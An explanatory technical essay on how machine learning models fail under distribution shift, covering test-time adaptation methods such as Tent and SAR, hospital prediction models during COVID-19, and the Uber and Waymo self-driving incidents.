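A detector that rejects foggy images prevents some wrong answers, but the model still can't recognise a car in fog. Test-time adaptation tries to fix this by updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It can work very well when only the appearance of the inputs has changed. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) used a method of the same name to cut a network's error rate on small photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions from 40.8% to 14.3%. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested Tent on a different network, using corrupted images of which half showed novel objects. Tent lowered accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% without adaptation to 79.1%.

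Most research still concerns the easier case where p(y|x) stays the same, and *Tempora* (2026) notes that the field mainly tests on artificial corruptions of this kind. Real shifts often combine covariate and label shift, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). For models that adapt continually, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* calls the combination of novel classes and changed appearance "largely open".

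### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each feature on a standard scale. Such a layer computes

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. A deployed network normally uses a fixed μ and σ estimated from the training data. The simplest form of adaptation discards these and computes new ones from each batch of test images.

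Suppose a feature averages +2 for class A and −2 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the network predicts A whenever the feature is above 0. Fog adds 3 to every value, which moves the averages to 5 and 1, so the network labels most class B images as A. In a batch with equal numbers of A and B, the mean is 3, and subtracting it restores the averages to +2 and −2. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes the scale but leaves every image on the same side of 0.

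If the batch contains only A, its mean is 5. Subtracting 5 moves the average of A to 0, which is the decision boundary, so half of the images get the wrong label.

| Share of A in the foggy batch | Batch mean | Average of A after recentring | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | +2 | 58% | 98% |
| 90% | 4.6 | +0.4 | 92% | 69% |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

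Fog and a larger share of A both raise the batch mean, and recentring removes the effect of both. Whether the unadapted network does better than the recentred one depends on the direction of the fog's effect. In a batch of only B, recentring also gives 50% accuracy, but the unadapted network gets only 16%.

### Making predictions more confident

Tent adds a second procedure to the first. For each batch, it

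1. recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer and classifies the images;
2. calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is lower for more confident predictions;
3. changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy;
4. uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

With two classes, a prediction of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.50, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. Wang and colleagues chose to minimise entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right. They update less than 1% of the network's parameters, which limits how far it can drift from what it learned in training. But Tent can fail even when the test data contain no new classes. In their test of a network trained on handwritten digits and applied to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

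Let z be the log-odds of the first of two classes and p its probability. Then

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

so lowering the entropy pushes z further from 0, on whichever side it started. The push is strongest when the leading class has a probability of about 82%, and almost vanishes when the network is already certain. A tram that looks 80% like a lorry therefore has a large influence on the update, which makes the network more confident that the tram is a lorry. Because all images share γ and β, the same update also changes how the network classifies real cars and lorries.

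A model that adapts at test time can also start to misclassify a known class that has not appeared recently. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two batches that contain only one class. Each update moves the decision boundary further from that class, until it has passed the other class. When the other class appears, the network mislabels it. Entropy does not reveal the failure. In one of the paper's experiments, entropy fell at all three learning rates, but accuracy collapsed at two of them.

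### Novel objects among corrupted images

Hu and colleagues filled half of every batch with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs of known classes and the other half with house numbers with the same corruptions. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, mixed corrupted ImageNet photographs with equally corrupted images from six sets of novel objects, one set at a time. They tuned each method on the first combination of dataset and corruption, then kept its settings fixed, as a developer would have to.

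The table gives accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting novel objects, both in per cent. EATA is a version of Tent that learns only from varied images it classifies confidently, and limits how much important weights can change. SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also skips low-confidence images, and resets the weights after a collapse. UniEnt and UAPA, the latter from Hu and colleagues, are designed to separate novel objects from known ones before updating. TALOR is from Yang and colleagues.

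| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.7 | 77.9 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Tent | 79.1 | 67.8 | – | – |
| EATA | 76.2 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 62.6 |
| SAR | 78.4 | 66.2 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.2 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| UAPA | 84.5 | 96.2 | – | – |
| TALOR on the unadapted network | – | – | 55.9 | 83.5 |

On CIFAR-10, recomputing the normalisation statistics alone raised accuracy to 84.2% and AUROC to 80.4%, so Tent's losses came from its confidence updates. With SAR on ImageNet, accuracy on known classes barely changed while the network became much worse at recognising novel objects, a failure that would be easy to miss in practice. The likely reason, given in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), is that Tent-style updates lower the entropy of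 both known and novel inputs, which removes the difference a detector relies on.

Results also vary widely with the choice of novel objects, which averages don't show. EATA's accuracy on the same known ImageNet classes was 55.8% when the stream contained one set of novel objects and 17.7% when it contained another, a collection of textures. The unadapted network scored 49.8% in both cases. EATA's results also changed with the known classes. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it had the lowest accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

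UAPA filters images using a novelty score like those in the previous section, which combines the similarity between an image's features and the known classes with a measure of the network's uncertainty. If the score is below a threshold, the update lowers the entropy of the network's prediction for that image. Otherwise, it raises it. This relies on the score separating known objects from novel ones, which is fairly easy when telling animals from house numbers. When Hu and colleagues instead held back a fifth of the classes in each CIFAR dataset as novel, UAPA's AUROC was only 64.3%. Its accuracy was 74.5%, against 73.7% for Tent and 66.8% without adaptation, so Tent can still help when novel objects are present. Choosing the threshold is also a difficulty, since Hu and colleagues used 0.65 for one network and 0.9 for another.

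TALOR adjusts the features without changing the network's weights. It divides them into directions to which the network's last layer responds strongly and directions to which it responds weakly. It uses the weak directions to estimate how far the corruption has moved the strong ones, then subtracts that movement. The method assumes that the weak directions carry information about the corruption but not about the class. It depends little on identifying novel objects. When Yang and colleagues gave it the true division into known and novel images, AUROC rose from 83.5% to 86.3% and accuracy hardly changed. However, TALOR could not repair a network that had already collapsed. Adding it to EATA on the textures raised accuracy from 17.7% to 17.9%.

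### Changed label frequencies

Label frequencies can change over a whole test set or only within each batch, and both changes affect a network that adapts batch by batch. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) kept all ten CIFAR-10 classes equally common overall but ordered the corrupted images so that those of the same class tended to arrive in long runs. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) made the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two studies used different networks, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

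| Mix of classes | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | Tent | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 57.7 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 (NOTE) |
| Long runs of one class | 57.7 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 78.9 (NOTE) |
| Balanced | 71.7 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.5 (Tent with DART) |
| Commonest class 100 times the rarest | 71.4 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 88.2 (Tent with DART) |

The corruptions are the same within each pair of rows, so the losses come from the change in the mix of classes. The errors also follow the pattern in the example with A and B. Jang and Chung found that accuracy dropped furthest for the most common classes, and that the network mainly confused them with similar ones, such as aeroplanes with ships and cats with dogs.

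Gong and colleagues also used three streams in their recorded order. One was driving video with computer-generated rain, and the other two were readings from body-worn sensors and from phones, collected from people who were not in the training data. Tent lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 60.4% on the driving video, from 37.4% to 35.9% on the body-worn sensors and from 49.8% to 44.0% on the phones. These results matter more for deployment than those on the rearranged photographs, because nobody chose the order to make the method fail.

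Adaptation can still help when appearance and label frequencies change together. On PACS, where both differ between photographs, cartoons and other styles, Jang and Chung report 60.7% accuracy without adaptation, 76.8% with Tent and 81.6% after adding their repair.

The effect of adaptation also depends on how the network normalises its data. Niu and colleagues presented corrupted ImageNet images one class at a time. Tent reduced average accuracy from 18.0% to 2.1% in a network with batch normalisation, but raised it from 29.9% to 47.3% in a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately. Separate normalisation removes the recentring problem, but confidence updates can still reduce accuracy. On images with artificial snow, Tent lowered the same transformer's accuracy from 15.8% to 7.7%.

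*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that the best method for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with words, depends on the kind of shift. Updating normalisation layers works well on corruptions but less well on natural shifts. When images of the same class arrive together, existing methods designed for CLIP stay fairly stable but don't exploit the uneven mix of classes.

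### Repairs for changed label frequencies

NOTE keeps a balanced memory of 64 recent images with their predicted labels. When an image from a less common class arrives, it replaces one from the most common class. The network then updates on the memory instead of the latest batch. This method assumes that the predictions are accurate enough to balance the memory and that every class appears from time to time. It would store an image of a novel object under the label of a known class.

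Much of NOTE's gain comes from a new normalisation layer that Gong and colleagues added to the network, which corrects the statistics for a single image only if they differ greatly from those in training. Using the layer requires retraining the network, which some developers cannot do. On the long runs of CIFAR-10 images, the layer alone raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.4%. Adding a memory that sampled evenly over time raised it to 79.5%, and balancing that memory by predicted class as well gave 78.9%.

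DART, Jang and Chung's method, corrects for the mix of classes. The label-frequency corrections described earlier assume that each class looks the same as before, which is false when images are corrupted. DART instead trains a small second network before deployment, using batches of labelled training images with many different class mixes. This network learns to recognise an uneven mix and adjust the classifier's predictions. Its inputs are the average prediction and the average confidence. The average prediction alone is misleading because, under extreme imbalance, the classifier becomes so uncertain that its average prediction looks balanced again.

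DART assumes that an uneven mix of classes makes the model confuse the same classes under every corruption, and it works less well with more classes. In the most uneven CIFAR-100 test, a version of DART raised the adapted network's accuracy from 9.3% to 49.1%, above the unadapted network's 41.5%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it raised accuracy only from 3.4% to 8.2%, while the unadapted network scored 18.1%.

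SAR combines filtering with two other safeguards. In the transformer test with one class at a time, Niu and colleagues added them in turn:

- Updating on confident images only raised average accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%. This assumes that the confident predictions are mostly right.
- Favouring weights for which small changes do not greatly raise the entropy brought it to 54.5%.
- Restoring the original values of the updated weights when average entropy became extremely low brought it to 58.2%. This assumes that collapse shows up as extreme confidence, and it limits damage only after some has occurred.

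On a residual network that normalises groups of features within each image, SAR still reduced accuracy on snow from 40.4% to 23.9%.

LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its outputs, so that images with similar features in the same batch get similar labels. It assumes that such images usually belong to the same class. LAME helps when images of the same class arrive in runs, but not when images are shuffled. To test whether settings carry over to new conditions, Boudiaf and colleagues chose each method's settings on 12 scenarios and then used them on seven others. Average accuracy on those seven was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. When they replaced the network with one of the same design trained slightly differently, the figures were 53.4%, 28.5% and 57.7%.

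One test by Hu and colleagues combines corruption, novel objects and batches that each contain a single class. On a transformer that recognises 200 kinds of object, Tent lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 14.9%. UAPA reached 23.3%, but its AUROC for novel objects was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. A method can therefore avoid harm in this setting, but none in the test gained much.

### When the meaning of a label changes

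In the corruption tests, every image of a known class keeps its original label, so the experiments provide no evidence about adaptation to a changed class definition.

Adaptation that works as intended can even make such a change more harmful. Suppose fog arrives in the example with A and B, and someone also swaps the class names. In a balanced batch, recentring raises accuracy from 58% to 98% under the old names but lowers it from 42% to 2% under the new ones. Unlabelled images cannot reveal the swap, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

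*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a more realistic example, in which a model predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and the definition of "complications" later expands to include more outcomes. It concludes that adaptation is impossible here without labelled data from the new setting. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) recommends periodic retraining on fresh data, and in the census experiments described earlier, labels for even 32 people could help. None of the repairs for test-time adaptation uses such labels. In the flu example, NOTE's memory would sort patients by the old definition, DART would have been trained on it, and SAR's reset would restore weights trained on it.

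## Hospital prediction models when a new disease arrived

Researchers chose the shifts in the experiments with adapting models, but hospitals faced an unplanned one in spring 2020. COVID-19 brought in large numbers of patients unlike those in older records, while many other people stayed away. Fever and low oxygen often had a new cause, and that diagnosis was missing from the models' training data. The inputs, their relation to the labels and the set of possible diagnoses all changed within weeks.

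### Sepsis alerts

Many US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame a change in the hospital's patients that "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Their account is first-hand, because one of them chaired the committee that made the decision, but their letter gives no figures for the model's accuracy.

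The change resembles the one in the clinic example, where smoke made healthy people cough. COVID-19 gave many people without a bacterial infection a fever, so fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. A COVID-19 test result as an input would help distinguish the two kinds of fever, but no pre-pandemic record contained one, so the model could not have learned to use it.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

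| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the three weeks before the disease arrived to the three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. If the fall in patient numbers had consisted only of patients without alerts, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, which cancelled operations alone cannot explain.

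The alert counts show that the inputs changed, but not whether the relation between the inputs and sepsis changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and they point out that even accurate alerts can overload staff. The evidence that the relation between fever and sepsis changed is the judgement of clinicians at Michigan.

Whether an alert was right also depends on the definition of sepsis. COVID-19 can cause sepsis without a bacterial infection. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found virus-associated sepsis in 28% of COVID-19 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for a patient whose sepsis is purely viral is correct if the label is "sepsis" but wrong if it is "bacterial sepsis". Many hospitals respond to alerts with procedures that assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert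 could prompt the wrong response.

The model also had weaknesses unrelated to COVID-19. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Some of the spurious alerts at Michigan might therefore have occurred in any year.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of the model as a penalised regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. It was not a deep network, but the case is still informative because the problem lay in the training records, which had no examples of COVID-19 for a deep network to learn from either. The Michigan case does not show whether a deep network would have produced more false alerts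 or fewer.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, built from decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in four US health systems, but the model still raised many false alarms. As of May 2025, Epic reported 125 healthcare organisations using the first version and 78 using the second.

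### Admissions from an emergency department

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, measured accuracy as well as changes in the patients. They trained an XGBoost model to predict whether Southampton General, an English hospital, would admit a patient from its emergency department. The inputs included age, means of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and medical history. They trained the model on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onwards, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the national lockdown of March 2020 and on 4,726 visits between the start of lockdown and the end of April.

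The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a small loss for such a large change in patients. The hospital was admitting a larger share of its patients, but this label shift alone would not lower the AUROC. People with minor injuries may have stayed at home, which would be a covariate shift. They are easy to recognise as patients who will be discharged, so the remaining patients would have been harder to tell apart. Doctors may also have changed whom they admitted, which would be a concept shift. Duckworth and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

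Another measure, average precision, rose during lockdown. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and it can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose a model catches 75% of admissions and wrongly flags 20% of discharged patients. If 30% of patients need admission, 62% of its flags are correct. If half of patients need admission, 75% of its flags are correct, even if it now wrongly flags 25% of discharged patients. Duckworth and colleagues likewise found that, with the share of admissions caught held at 75%, the model raised more false alarms during lockdown.

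*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of deaths after surgery, found that the AUROC of the XGBoost models barely changed while the trade-off between precision and the share of deaths caught became much worse. A hospital that monitors only one of these measures can therefore miss a serious decline.

COVID-19 was a new input value for the Southampton model, while the possible labels were still "admitted" and "discharged". The hospital's record system at first had no category for the disease, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded signs such as low oxygen in a more detailed field. The hospital later added a "COVID-19" category, which a model trained earlier would have to treat as missing information.

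Duckworth and colleagues propose monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. If accuracy falls while the contributions stay the same, they would suspect a concept shift. In spring 2020 both the contributions and the accuracy changed, so this rule could not identify the cause.

### Diagnosing COVID-19 from blood tests

Other models had the new disease as their label. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the result of a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus, from routine blood tests, age, sex and type of admission. The records came from a hospital in Linz, Austria, and covered July 2019 to December 2020. Of the 127,115 samples, 1,573 were positive and 116,067 were from 2019, before the virus had reached Austria. The table gives the AUROC of XGBoost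 and of a neural network under three increasingly strict tests.

| Test | Positive samples in the test set | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all patients | 1% | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Random split, tested only on patients from 2020 | 8% | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Trained up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 32% | 0.814 | 0.784 |

The first test was too easy because every patient from 2019 was negative, so a model could score well by detecting anything that differed between the two years. The inputs even recorded which blood tests doctors had ordered. In the second test, all the patients had been suspected of having COVID-19 or had at least been given a PCR test, and many of the negative patients probably had symptoms similar to those of the positive ones.

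Roland and colleagues attribute the further loss in the third test to changes over time. As at Southampton, a change in label frequencies alone cannot explain the lower AUROC, but a shortage of examples might explain part of it. Only 291 patients had tested positive by the end of October, compared with 785 in the last two months. The third test therefore had roughly 230 positive patients for training, while the second had about 620.

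All six kinds of model tested did worse at each step. The study reports a p-value of 0.016 for each step, which is the chance of six fair coin tosses all coming up tails. But the six models learned from the same patients, so their drops in performance are not independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

They also checked whether a model's score in one month predicted its score in the next. In most months from June to December, the model did worse than expected from the previous month's score, but in December it did significantly better. When conditions change this quickly, a recent test is therefore unreliable and may overestimate or underestimate how well the model will do.

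### What retraining recovered

A preprint of the Linz study, *Machine Learning based COVID-19 Diagnosis from Blood Tests* (2021), compares retraining intervals from one month to seven and reports a higher AUROC with more frequent retraining. The researchers also gave recent samples more weight. Using data from May to October, they chose a weight of 3 for samples from the latest month, 2 for those from the month before and 0.01 for those from 2019. The 116,067 samples from 2019 together therefore counted for about as much as 1,200 samples with a weight of 1.

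The weighting raised the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.850 on the months used to choose it, but only from 0.800 to 0.812 on November and December. The gain on November and December is the fair estimate, and it is small compared with the loss in the table. The method also needs a steady supply of new labels, so the hospital would have to keep giving PCR tests to some of the patients the model was meant to screen.

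Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested updates to an LSTM, a deep network that processes a sequence of measurements over time. The network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, trained the network on data from 2010 to 2018, and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

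Their shift detector compared the network's outputs on old and new patients, which requires no labels. It found no shift when they pooled the pandemic months, because pooling hid a brief change. When they examined two weeks at a time, it found a shift in April 2020. Updating the network after each detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not at all. The reported gain over a network that was never updated is implausibly large, so only its direction is useful. Too much training on recent patients made the network lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

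Hospitals could make these updates only after the first patients arrived. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of surgical patients in Germany, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change.

### What else changed in the same weeks

The timing of these failures links them closely to the pandemic. In the sepsis study, alerts were stable for the eight weeks before the first case and rose within weeks of it. But in the same weeks, hospitals cancelled operations and changed whom they tested and how they kept records, so we cannot tell from the timing how much was due to the disease and how much to the hospitals' response.

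Changes in record-keeping or routine can make a model perform worse even without a new disease. In their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated when the hospital changed its record software, although the measurements themselves were the same. They also cite a study in which the timing of a laboratory test was a better predictor than its result for up to 86% of tests. When a hospital starts giving every new patient the same tests, ordering one no longer indicates that a doctor is concerned about that patient.

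Shappell and colleagues found that the death rate among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4% in the first months of the pandemic to 14.9% in late 2022, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed near 14.5%. Treatment, vaccination and new variants could all have contributed to the fall. A model retrained in spring 2020 would have learned a risk of death from COVID-19 sepsis more than twice as high as the risk in late 2022.

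Model performance also declines slowly in ordinary years. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used for US veterans, therefore measures the change from 2016 to 2018 separately from the change between 2019 and 2020. This design shows how much decline to expect without a pandemic, but it can't separate the effects of the different things that the pandemic changed.

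The methods described earlier for dividing a performance loss between covariate and concept shift could reduce the uncertainty, but only for kinds of patients present in both periods. They would also count an unrecorded change in treatment as concept shift. The hospital studies therefore show that performance changed when COVID-19 arrived, but not how much of the change came from each shift.

### Chest X-rays with some diseases withheld

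Researchers can isolate the effect of an unfamiliar disease by leaving known diseases out of training. Shi, Malhi and colleagues did this in *CheXseen* (2021), using CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained networks to recognise "no disease" and three common conditions, including an enlarged heart. They withheld six other conditions, including fractures and pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung).

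Shi and colleagues trained one network without any images showing certain diseases, and a second with those images but without labels for those diseases. They then tested how well each network distinguished disease from no disease on 500 X-ray studies labelled by radiologists. When a withheld disease appeared alone, the first network's AUROC was 0.028 lower than the second's. When it appeared with a familiar disease, the difference was only 0.004, because the familiar disease was enough to show that the patient was ill.

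Shi and colleagues conclude that networks tend to classify an unseen disease as "no disease" when it appears alone. This error is dangerous because it could delay treatment. But the differences in AUROC are modest, and they don't show how many patients a hospital would miss at the threshold it used.

*Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with the broader task of separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and their use on unseen diseases. Shi and colleagues included a network of this type for comparison. Its AUROC was 0.010 higher than that of the network trained without the withheld diseases, but its training data included those diseases under the label "any disease".

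The network trained without any examples of the withheld diseases still produced features that helped to detect them. Shi and colleagues used 200 labelled X-ray studies to train a small classifier on these features to recognise whether any withheld disease was present. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.875 when the features came from a network trained on all the diseases. Some of this success may come from withheld diseases that often occur alongside diseases in the training data, which can then serve as clues.

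The classifier also needed labelled examples of the withheld diseases, which no hospital has when a new disease first appears. All the images came from one collection, so the experiment introduced new diseases without the changes in patients, testing and record-keeping that accompanied COVID-19.

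## Road accidents and recalls involving unfamiliar objects and scenes

A driverless car acts on its own predictions within seconds, whereas hospital staff can question a sepsis alert before acting on it. The car's software detects and classifies the objects around it, predicts where they will go, and chooses how to steer and brake. Developers need to improve the software's perception if it fails to recognise a hazard, but a better detector will not help if the software recognises the hazard and then does the wrong thing. Accident reports and recall notices sometimes contain enough detail to tell these failures apart.

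### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a timeline of what the software detected and predicted.

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Its surroundings were within the conditions Uber had approved. The software worked only on roads Uber had mapped, and Uber allowed testing at night.

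The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

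| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
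| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected the woman first, and the later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. She walked from the left-turn lanes, across the next lane and into the car's path, but the software never predicted that she would cross.

The software needs the earlier positions to calculate a person's speed. Suppose a person is 8 metres to the left of a car's path, and one second later she is 6.6 metres away. She is moving at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in about 4.7 seconds. If the software discards the first position and treats her as stationary, it predicts that she will stay 6.6 metres away.

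Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough, because the software also used the label to assign the object a goal. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than one reading, the software predicted that the object would travel along the neighbouring lane, which was also wrong.

The NTSB attributes the failure to Uber's design, which made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Her bicycle may also have contributed, since a person pushing one looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, but the timeline alone cannot show how much. Finding out would require replaying the same scene without the bicycle.

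Under either explanation, the case resembles a joint shift. The combination of person, bicycle and place was unusual, and the normal relation between an object's lane and its direction of travel did not hold.

The label "other" partly served as an out-of-distribution detector, marking unknown objects much as models tested on road-anomaly datasets do. It did not protect the woman, because the next stage of the software treated unknown objects as stationary.

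### Why the car did not brake in time

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car could not avoid it within the software's limits of 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for the rate of change in braking. In such situations, which Uber classed as emergencies, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the software still could not avoid the crash after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

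A rough estimate from the recorded speeds puts the car about 48 metres away when the software predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres within its ordinary limits, ignoring delays in the computer and brakes. A correct prediction at that moment might therefore have been just enough to prevent the crash.

The car had only about 22 metres left to travel 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately instead of after a one-second delay, within the same limits, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could change to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

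Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

The car also had a human operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB concludes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to do so, because she was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

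The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, where people stop watching a system that usually works. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include the software's errors in its statement of probable cause. It expected a system under development to have such limitations, and faulted Uber for not managing the risk they posed.

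Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a replay of the sensor data from the crash, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the developers already knew about this one. Uber had also changed several things at once, so the replay does not show which changes mattered.

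### A pickup towed backwards

Driverless cars have no operator on board to correct a wrong prediction. When a company finds a safety defect in these cars, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. This notice is called a recall, although the remedy is usually a software update and the cars may stay in the fleet.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the robotaxi company Waymo describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared turn lane, at an angle that left the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured no one.

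Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, and reports no failure to detect it. It does not explain why the prediction was wrong. One plausible reason is that the direction a vehicle faces normally indicates where it will go, but this pickup's did not. If so, a familiar object looked unusual and its appearance was also related to its movement in an unusual way, which is again a joint shift.

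Two Waymo cars collided with the same pickup within a few minutes, although Waymo calls such an encounter exceptionally rare. All the cars in a fleet can share the same weakness, so once one car had mishandled the pickup, the next car with the same software was likely to do so too. The recall covered all 444 vehicles with the affected software, and Waymo had updated them by 12 January 2024.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

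On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The water carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to the recall, the defect is that a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane when it should stop. A system that only flagged unfamiliar scenes would not have prevented this, because the software had already flagged the hazard.

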